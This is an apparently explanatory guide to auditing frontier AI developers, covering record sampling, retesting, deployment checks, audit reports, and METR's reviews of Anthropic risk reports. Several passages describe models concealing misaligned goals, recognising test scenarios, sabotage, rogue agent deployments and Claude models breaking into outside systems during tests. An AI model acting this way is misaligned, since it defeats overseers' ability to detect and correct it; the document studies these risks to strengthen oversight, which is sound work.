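Before the drill at the repair company, the engineer on duty told the auditor that she could switch the assistant off in five minutes. The written instructions named a colleague who had left in April. During the drill, she found that her account lacked the necessary permission and had to wake her manager. The interview alone would have supported the company's claim, which the drill refuted. Reading the instructions alongside the interview and drill suggests that nobody transferred the colleague's duties or permissions when he left.

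The engineer was honestly mistaken. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor should ask for an explanation before choosing a grade. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards to stop them from using it to influence the conclusions.

Auditors should start with the versions that actually ran on the servers and look for an approval for each. If they start with the company's list of approved releases, they will miss any release that nobody approved, because it would not be on the list. Accountants have long used the first method. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US board that oversees company auditors, gives the example of starting from shipping documents to find sales that a company never recorded.

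#### Repeating the company's own tests

A company tests its models far more often than an outside auditor can, so it is worth checking whether its results are reliable. The auditor asks for a list of all the tests the company ran on a model, including those it abandoned, and compares the list with the computing logs. The auditor then chooses some of the tests at random and adds any that the release decision depended on.

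For each test, the auditor needs the questions, the settings, the scoring rule and the model's raw answers. Rescoring the saved answers can reveal mistakes or generous marking. Rerunning the whole test can show that the original result came from a lucky run or from settings the company did not report.

Two honest runs of the same test rarely give exactly the same result. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of a certain type of question, and each run uses 200 new questions of that type. The results of two runs will be within six percentage points of each other about 95 per cent of the time, so a gap of fifteen points needs an explanation but a gap of three does not. If the company ran the test ten times and reported only the best result, that result would be about three points too high on average. The auditor could easily mistake this for chance without a list of abandoned tests.

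Repeating a company's test checks its result, but not whether the test was a good one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to choose their own measures rather than only validate the company's. For example, the repair company might have tested its assistant on messages with spelling mistakes its engineers had inserted, but real tenants may mix two languages in a sentence or send a photograph with one word. An auditor who sampled real messages would get a better idea of how the assistant treats people who write imperfect English.

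#### Confirming that customers use the same model

To guard against configuration drift, the auditor has to compare the tested system with the live one. When the auditor has access to the servers, the simplest check is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If the tested model file has the same hash as the one on the live servers, the files are the same.

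The hash covers only the file, so the auditor also needs to copy the standing instructions, filters, tools and settings from the live system and compare them with those in the test version.

The auditor can also check from outside by opening an ordinary customer account without telling the company which one it is. They send the same few hundred messages to that account and to the test version, then see whether the two sets of answers differ more than two batches from the test version differ from each other. They should repeat this on several days, in case the company switches models after the test. If the company rents its model from a supplier, the auditor may have no file to inspect and would then have to rely on this comparison and the version names in the logs.

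### How many records to check

An auditor rarely has time to read every record. Suppose the repair company made about a thousand changes to its assistant last year, and its rules require two people to approve each change and the safety tests to pass first. The auditor wants to know how many of these release decisions to check. The calculations here are for a hypothetical audit.

If 5 per cent of the decisions broke the rules, a record chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that *n* records are all clean is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, the auditor needs 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> to be no more than 0.05, which gives

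*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

so the auditor checks 59 records. If the auditor looks at a record of a failure and recognises it only 80 per cent of the time, each record has only a 4 per cent chance of revealing one. Replacing 0.95 with 0.96 in the formula gives 74.

| Share of decisions that broke the rules | Records needed if the auditor recognises every failure | Records needed if the auditor recognises 80 per cent |
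|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

Accounting practice is close to the first figure. Under the sampling standard, an auditor who finds no failures among 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true failure rate being above 5 per cent is acceptably low. A table for auditors from HUD, the US housing department, sets a minimum of 65 items for important requirements and 50 for less important ones, where 90 per cent confidence is enough.

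If a company broke its rules in 1 per cent of decisions, an auditor who sampled 59 records would still find them all clean 55 per cent of the time, so a clean sample does not show that the company always follows its rules. A 1 per cent failure rate could mean ten bad releases a year, and one might be enough to hurt somebody. The PCAOB wants auditors to examine items individually when the risk of missing an error in one of them is unacceptable. For the repair company, this would mean checking every change that gave the assistant new powers, such as permission to pay refunds, and sampling the rest.

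A single failure in the sample makes the result much weaker. If one record in 60 broke the rules, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 8 per cent. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a rate of 5 per cent has to plan for 93 records from the start, because adding records after an unwelcome result does not give the same confidence.

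The cause of a failure also matters. Five late signatures may be due to carelessness, but if one engineer deliberately skipped a safety test because it kept failing, the auditor has reason to doubt much of the other material they have read. If a record is missing and the auditor can't check the decision another way, they should ordinarily count it as a failure, because otherwise a company could improve its result by losing files.

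### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula works only if the auditor chooses the records at random from a complete list, the records are independent of each other, and the pool is large. If the company had made only 100 changes and five broke the rules, 45 records would be enough. With 30 changes, the auditor might as well read them all.

Records from the same team are usually not independent, because people who work together pick up the same habits. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes the same problem with cows from the same herd. The auditor can correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of records from each team and *ρ* is the correlation between records from the same team. The same correction applies to auditors who miss the same faults. If the auditor takes ten records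 from each team and *ρ* is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and the sample grows from 59 to 166. Taking fewer records from each of more teams reduces the total number needed.

Concealment does more damage than any of this. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 decisions broke the rules, and someone deletes 40 of the 50 from the register before the auditor arrives. A sample of 59 then has only a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the remaining ten. If all 50 are deleted, the auditor could read the entire register and find no violations. The company can also hide violations by choosing which records to show, or by altering the records the auditor wants if it learns which they are a week ahead.

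A larger sample does not help against this. The auditor has to compare the register with sources that the same person could not easily have altered, such as server logs, the supplier's invoices and the update notices that landlords received. The auditor should also choose which records to check and ask for the files on the same day. These precautions make concealment harder but do not rule it out, so an auditor working at one of the lower assurance levels should state in the report that the result depends on honest records.

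### Signs of common failures

Some problems are easy to miss because each document or interview looks fine on its own.

When staff have left, the people who remain often say that a decision was before their time, or cannot explain a setting that they still use. Kim and colleagues found such gaps in both their pilots. In the matrix, a team that cannot explain many of its choices in preparing the data gets only a basic grade for process, even if the choices were good. The reason for the low grade is that a team that does not know why a limit exists may well remove it, though the grade may seem harsh on people who inherited the work. The auditor can sometimes fill the gaps by contacting former employees or reading the version history, which shows who changed the code and when.

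Records written after the event tend to be too neat. Ten risk assessments dated to different months may have the same wording and file creation dates on the same afternoon, the week before the audit. An assessment dated March may mention a feature launched in June. Staff can write up a missing record later if they date it truthfully, but it is evidence of what people remember now, and the auditor should not accept it as proof that they considered the risk before the release.

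An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the repair assistant gives the right urgency rating to 960 out of 1,000 test messages, and the company correctly reports 96 per cent accuracy. But only 20 of the messages are about gas leaks, and the assistant gets eight of those wrong. Its accuracy is 60 per cent on the messages where a mistake could kill someone, and nearly 97 per cent on the rest. The auditor should ask for results by type of message, starting with the most dangerous. Twenty messages are also too few to measure the problem well, so the next step would be to test several hundred more messages about gas leaks.

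## Judging a company's own claim that its risk is low

Some frontier AI developers write risk reports, in which they argue how large the risk from their own models is. An auditor may be able to start from such a report instead of raw evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations. By February 2026, Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months.

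A risk report can contain only accurate facts and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, so a reviewer has to test the argument as well as the facts.

### Taking a risk report apart

Anthropic's report of August 2026 is a useful example because the company set out its argument about misalignment as a list of claims. The auditor starts by restating the main conclusion in a form that could turn out to be false. For misalignment, it might read, "The models Anthropic had by 15 July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions." The auditor can then ask what probability "unlikely" stands for and which models count. Most of the report's analysis concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

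The next step is to list the claims that support the company's conclusion and decide what evidence would test each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight such claims, which are paraphrased here beside examples of what an auditor could request. Expected harm means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

| Anthropic's claim | What an auditor could request |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing harm unnoticed | Results of tests in which the testers trained the model to do its best |
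| The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low | The full incident log, and a description of the searches behind it |
| Severe misalignment that runs through everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | How often the same assessment catches models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned |
| The expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations is low | A comparison of the situations tested with the work the models really do |
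| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some situations | Proof that each safeguard was running, and the results of attacks on it |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that runs through everything | The same tests, on the assumption that the model is hostile throughout |
| Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen | A second list, by someone who has not read Anthropic's |
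| The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low | The names of everyone who can change training data or code without a second person's approval |

Cotra (2026) criticises companies for not making structured, standardised claims that others can cleanly verify (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic's list is structured, but claims that use words like "somewhat likely" are still hard to prove wrong.

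Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in everything it did. Its low overall risk rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists.

Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these particular models received, and its alignment assessment, which consists of tests and investigations for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic judges that each reason makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if no single flaw undermines them all.

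A made-up calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the assessment. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 10 per cent chance that a new one is misaligned throughout, and the assessment would miss 30 per cent of such models. If it finds nothing, and would never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3 per cent

But if the assessment misses 90 per cent of misaligned models, perhaps because they detect that they are being tested, the chance that the model is misaligned falls only to about 9 per cent. An auditor should ask how often the assessment identifies misaligned models before treating a finding of no misalignment as evidence of low risk.

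An auditor can find the premise that the conclusion depends on most by removing each claim in turn and checking what else becomes doubtful. Without the claim that the model's covert capabilities are limited, a clean assessment is weaker evidence, because the model might have concealed its goals, and the safeguards are also less convincing. Removing the claim about deliberately engineered misalignment would add one danger but leave most of the other claims intact. Anthropic's list of limitations starts with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

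### Looking for what the company left out

A danger missing from a company's report is harder to find than a weak argument, because the report contains no claim about it to dispute. The August report contained an example involving Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company found that its filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, and downgraded a conclusion from its February report. A reviewer could have read the February report closely without suspecting this. Finding the problem would have required listing every way people could reach the models and checking that the filters were running on each one.

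The claim about known misalignment has a similar weakness, since a company knows only about the incidents it has found. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested but not yet read, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

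### The pilot review of October 2025

METR, whose independence some critics dispute, has reviewed more of these reports than any other outsider named here. It grades each major claim on whether the company has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. It can therefore agree with a claim and still criticise the argument for it.

In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR read the full text, including passages Anthropic removed from the public version. It also read a draft review by an internal Anthropic team.

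METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist of assumptions that its own assessment depended on. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers. It also planned to interview employees who had not yet seen them and compare their accounts with the company's. METR managed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistency.

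The checklist also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. That reasoning is weaker evidence if training has put pressure on the model to make it look acceptable. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

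METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR still thought that Opus 4 might have misaligned goals that it did not put into words, and that Anthropic was too sure its tests would reveal them. METR accepted the conclusion largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. It also could not verify some of what it heard, including Anthropic's estimates of how much training had scaled up between models.

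### The reviews of March and May 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it raised two major objections.

The first concerned the alignment assessment. METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and it thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do.

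During this review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In one reply, Anthropic said that flaws in an experiment had probably made the model look better at concealed tasks than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Auditors should treat any admitted mistake as some evidence of other undetected errors, even when correcting it makes the company look safer.

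Part of Anthropic's case was that its models had little opportunity to sabotage research at other AI developers. In its review, METR also pointed out that this argument would be much weaker if another major developer started using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with poorer safeguards. Anthropic had included a condition covering this in 2025, but not in the new report.

The May review covered a different danger in Anthropic's February risk report, that AI could automate scientific research and so speed up dangerous discoveries. Most of Anthropic's tests of a model's ability to work alone had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had somewhat better tools.

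METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey.

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 per cent would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 per cent.
- Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose answers implied less risk.
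- The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

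Anthropic agreed to correct the miscounted answer. METR then published two reviews, one of the uncorrected report and one that anticipated the correction. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first. Without that review, the error and the criticism of it might have disappeared from the record.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report, but it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes. The public had also used the model for months, with no credible reports of it automating a field of science.

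A reviewer can agree that the risk is low and still reject the company's argument for it, just as a teacher who knows another proof can mark a student's answer correct and the proof wrong. Readers of a review should look for both verdicts. The verdict on the risk describes one model at one time, while the verdict on the argument indicates whether the company's method would detect danger in the next model.

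A company also cannot have evidence from months of public use when it decides whether to release a model, and it will never have such evidence for a model it uses only internally. Public use reveals some dangers better than others. People would probably notice if a model automated a whole field of science, but they might not notice careful sabotage.

In March, METR also gave some weight to Opus 4.6 having been on the market for weeks without a major incident. The fourth break-in that Anthropic discovered in August had happened in January and involved an early version of the same model. It occurred in testing rather than public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it shows that an absence of known incidents can partly reflect where people have looked.

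### Four companies at once

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR collected its own evidence rather than starting from any company's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored the models.

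METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company joined and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the remaining ones would make the industry look safer than it was.

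METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its report. It disputed redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. METR stands by its conclusions, but the lack of a ranking is not evidence that the four companies were equally safe.

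### The reviews of autumn 2026

In October, METR returned to the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. The reviewers had only the internal version, because they had started before Anthropic announced that it would give METR access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

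Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

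The public and internal versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company publicly described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to two.

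METR spent the autumn making its own estimate, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

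METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

These figures matter because Anthropic has set itself a threshold for the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has.

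The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the benchmark data alone cannot settle the matter. METR's starting period may also differ from the one in Anthropic's definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the companion to its assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the risk is high.

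An auditor also needs to establish what has doubled. Cotra separates overall progress from the work that produces it. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, Cotra estimates that they must do so two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, the pace rises with the square root of labour:

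speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour)

A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would need four to nine times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. A company could therefore honestly quote a factor of two or twelve for the same period, depending on whether it measured the speed-up in algorithms or in its staff's work.

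### The terms of each engagement

The dates in this table show how long each engagement lasted, not how many hours METR worked.

| Engagement | What METR saw | Time | Company's rights | Conclusion | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one interview | 20 August to 28 October | Review before publication, to protect secrets; Anthropic changed nothing | Sabotage risk very low | The model might have misaligned goals that the tests would miss |
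| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | 11 February to 4 March | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one point | Risk very low but not negligible | Weak alignment tests; little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Private supplement, survey questions, material from the March review | 6 March to 27 April | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither | Risk very low, based partly on outside evidence | Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate |
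| Four-company pilot, 2026 | Most capable internal models, with their written reasoning; private information on use and monitoring | 16 February to 16 March | Silent exit; redaction of own information; no approval of the public report | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Not applicable: METR made its own assessment |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | "Relatively lightweight" | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither | Risk probably low | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
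| Research acceleration assessment, November 2026 | About 15 interviews; staff surveys; data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use | 11 weeks, with about 2.5 full-time staff | Redaction of anything non-public; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Progress about twice as fast as before | Not applicable: METR made its own estimate |
| Companion review, November 2026 | Private version of the August report, and data from the acceleration assessment | Part of the same project | Redaction of anything non-public | Risk from the July models low | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |

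Any vetoed review would be missing from a table of published reviews. In the March and May engagements, METR reduced this problem by securing the right to say publicly that a review was under way. If a review had then been blocked, people could have asked why it never appeared.

Anthropic redacted very little when it had the power to block a whole review, and far more in November, probably because METR had seen more. A review of a written argument can usually avoid trade secrets, but the best evidence on how fast a company's research is moving consists largely of them. METR reports that Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Deeper access can therefore improve an auditor's conclusion but leave the public with less of the evidence for it.

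### Why "the model can't do it" expires first

An argument that risk is low because the models are limited can be sound, and it may be the best one available. But the company is working hard to make its models more capable, and the argument fails if they become capable enough.

Over eight months, the evidence that Anthropic's models had limited abilities went from a measured weakness to a judgement about what a model probably could not do. In the pilot report, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and METR agreed. By February 2026, most of the relevant tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, and the argument depended on the opinions of 16 employees. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR (2026) could not find an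 upper limit to the model's abilities with those tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

A company can't keep relying on the same argument that its risk is low, because its next model may not have the same limits. The argument still applies to the old model, which stays roughly as capable as it was, although better tools can extend what it does. If progress doubles in speed, a safety margin that would have lasted a year lasts about six months.

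A company's argument that its risk is low can stay true for longer if it relies on safeguards rather than on its models' limited abilities. The company can strengthen its safeguards as its models improve, and an auditor can test them again. To keep relying on limited abilities, the company would have to stop improving its models. An argument based on safeguards still needs renewing, since a control that stopped one model may not stop a more capable one. It can also be false from the start, as it was for the contractors' conversations that bypassed Anthropic's filters.

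An auditor who accepts a claim of low risk should say which kind of premise the claim depends on. If it depends on the models' limited ability, the auditor's conclusion should name the models it covers and expire when the company starts using a more capable one, even internally. The auditor should also ask to see the safeguards planned for a more capable model before that model exists, because once it does, the old argument may already have failed.

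### How close METR came to AAL-2

The acceleration assessment of autumn 2026 was METR's deepest engagement, and its length, interviews and data on computing power resemble those of an AAL-2 audit. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, but AAL-2 does not require such access.

METR's methods match those of AAL-2 less well. METR reanalysed Anthropic's benchmark scores under different assumptions, whereas AAL-2 calls for repeating some of the tests. A reanalysis can show that a trend depends on a convenient choice of dates, but it can't reveal a flaw in the benchmarks. AAL-2 also includes extensive attacks on safeguards, which would not have helped answer a question about the speed of research.

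METR had attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, but adding that exercise to the autumn assessment would not produce an AAL-2 audit of the company. The two covered different questions and were several months apart, during which Anthropic's models changed. The fairest grade is probably near AAL-2 for the single claim that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and no grade for the company as a whole.

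That grade also describes METR's position better than the public's. The published assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot choose between them without seeing it.

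## Reporting the result and keeping it current

Most people who rely on an audit see only the auditor's report, and often only a summary of it. Brundage and colleagues want reports on frontier developers to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers also need to know the criteria, what access the auditor received and how the company responded. The auditor of the hypothetical repair assistant might fill in these parts as follows.

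| Part | What the auditor writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems, risks and dates the audit covers | The assistant as tenants used it in March, and five claims about it |
| Exclusions | What the auditor left out, and why | How the original developer trained the model, because the company has no records of it |
| Criteria | The standard for each claim, with its date | The company's own limit of 15 minutes for switching the assistant off |
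| Access received | What the auditor saw, and what the company refused | Live records, settings and staff, but not tenants' photographs, for privacy reasons |
| Level of assurance | How far readers can rely on each conclusion | Reasonable for urgency ratings, limited for leaks between landlords |
| Findings by severity | The problems, worst first | Wrong ratings for gas leaks, then the slow switch-off |
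| Reasoning | How the evidence leads to each conclusion | The test messages, the scoring rule and the calculation |
| Recommendations | What to fix, who should do it and by when | The head of operations sends every message about gas to a person, starting today |
| Auditee's response | What the company accepts or disputes | It accepts the finding on gas leaks but calls the sample too small |

The auditor should give a reason for every exclusion. A reader has more cause to worry if the company denied access than if the auditor ran out of money or the risk did not apply.

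Auditors should rate a problem's severity by the harm it could cause, not by how hard it is to fix. The repair company could fix its problem with gas leaks in an afternoon, but the report should still list it first because somebody could die before it is fixed.

The reasoning should be detailed enough for another auditor, with the full report and the same access, to repeat the main steps and reach a similar conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the lead auditor sign the findings, because requiring signatures has improved results in financial auditing.

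### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Suppose the auditor has four results from March. In 1,000 matched pairs of messages, the assistant rated the fluent version "urgent" 412 times and the version in imperfect English 408 times. No planted record appeared in 500 conversations. Staff took 40 minutes to switch the assistant off in the drill. The assistant rated 960 of the company's 1,000 test messages correctly, but got eight of the 20 about gas leaks wrong.

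An overstated conclusion might read:

> Our independent audit confirms that the assistant is safe, secure and free from bias. Its urgency ratings are 96 per cent accurate, and it cannot reveal one landlord's records to another. The company has a sound emergency procedure.

A sound one might read:

> The assistant wrongly rated 8 of 20 messages about gas leaks, so landlords should not rely on it for these. Staff took 40 minutes to switch it off, against a limit of 15. Tenants who wrote imperfect English got an "urgent" rating about as often as fluent writers did, within the agreed margin of two percentage points. We did not test for other kinds of bias. In 500 conversations, we found no information leaking between landlords, but other methods might produce a leak. Our favourable conclusions lapse if the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

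The phrase "free from bias" covers age, disability and much else, but the auditor tested only language. The auditor can be fairly direct about the language result. If the two versions of a message got different ratings in 44 of the pairs, the gap is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.7, which is entirely within the agreed margin.

"Cannot" is wrong because a system with a fairly high leak rate could still produce no leaks in 500 conversations. When a problem appears in none of *n* random trials, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.6 per cent here. At that rate, 10,000 conversations a month could produce 60 leaks. This limit applies only to conversations like those tested, and a determined thief would try other kinds.

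The 96 per cent figure is correct, but a landlord who read only that might trust the assistant to handle a gas leak. The company has a written emergency procedure, but it failed the only time anyone tried it.

A company's advertisement could still quote only the sentence about imperfect English, so the contract should require the company to publish the whole conclusion or none of it.

### Who gets which version

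Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company writes the summary, the auditor would attest that it is fair.

The board needs the full version because it can order repairs and dismiss managers, but it doesn't need working instructions for an attack. The auditor can give those only to the engineers who will fix the weakness. The public summary should mention that the weakness exists, unless that would help an attacker before the company has fixed it.

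The company should see a draft, since auditors make mistakes. Besides correcting facts, it could supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, though Brundage and colleagues would allow this only at set points. The auditor can keep this from turning into a negotiation by asking for every objection in writing, with the disputed sentence and the evidence for changing it.

For example, the repair company might produce a server log showing that the switch-off took 37 minutes rather than 40. The auditor corrects the number, but the company still missed its limit. If the company asks the auditor to write that "response times could be improved", the auditor keeps the original wording because the company has offered no evidence. If the company reports that it has since fixed the permissions, that claim goes in the company's response, with the date and a note that nobody has repeated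 the drill.

The auditor should also disclose what changed after the company saw the draft. Jurkovic and colleagues did so in October 2026, reporting that Anthropic's feedback led to small wording changes and an improvement in method but did not alter any conclusion. Sometimes the company revises its own document during the review. METR (2026) handled this by publishing separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

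### Reading a redaction statement

METR puts a redaction statement at the top of its reviews. Under the approach to transparency it set out in October 2026, it has the right to disclose whether the company removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. In its November assessment, after Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions, but added that some were hard to describe without revealing the removed material.

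This statement implies that the conclusions depend heavily on evidence outsiders cannot check. It also shows that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Readers cannot tell from it whether the missing evidence would make Anthropic look better or worse, so they should not treat the redactions as a sign of guilt.

The wording of a statement about redactions matters, because a report can say that no important information was redacted even when other details were removed. In its study of four companies, METR stated that, except where noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR explained in a footnote that it noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies had also removed some interesting supporting details without any note.

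A review with no redactions can still rest on limited evidence, because a company can leave evidence out of its risk report from the start. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that it had only summarised. The reviewers did not assess whether excluding that material was appropriate. By contrast, METR (2025) assessed what Anthropic had cut from the public version of its pilot report and found the cuts justified on balance.

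### Whether the evidence itself should be public

Anthropic's redactions led to a dispute with the UK Parliament. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

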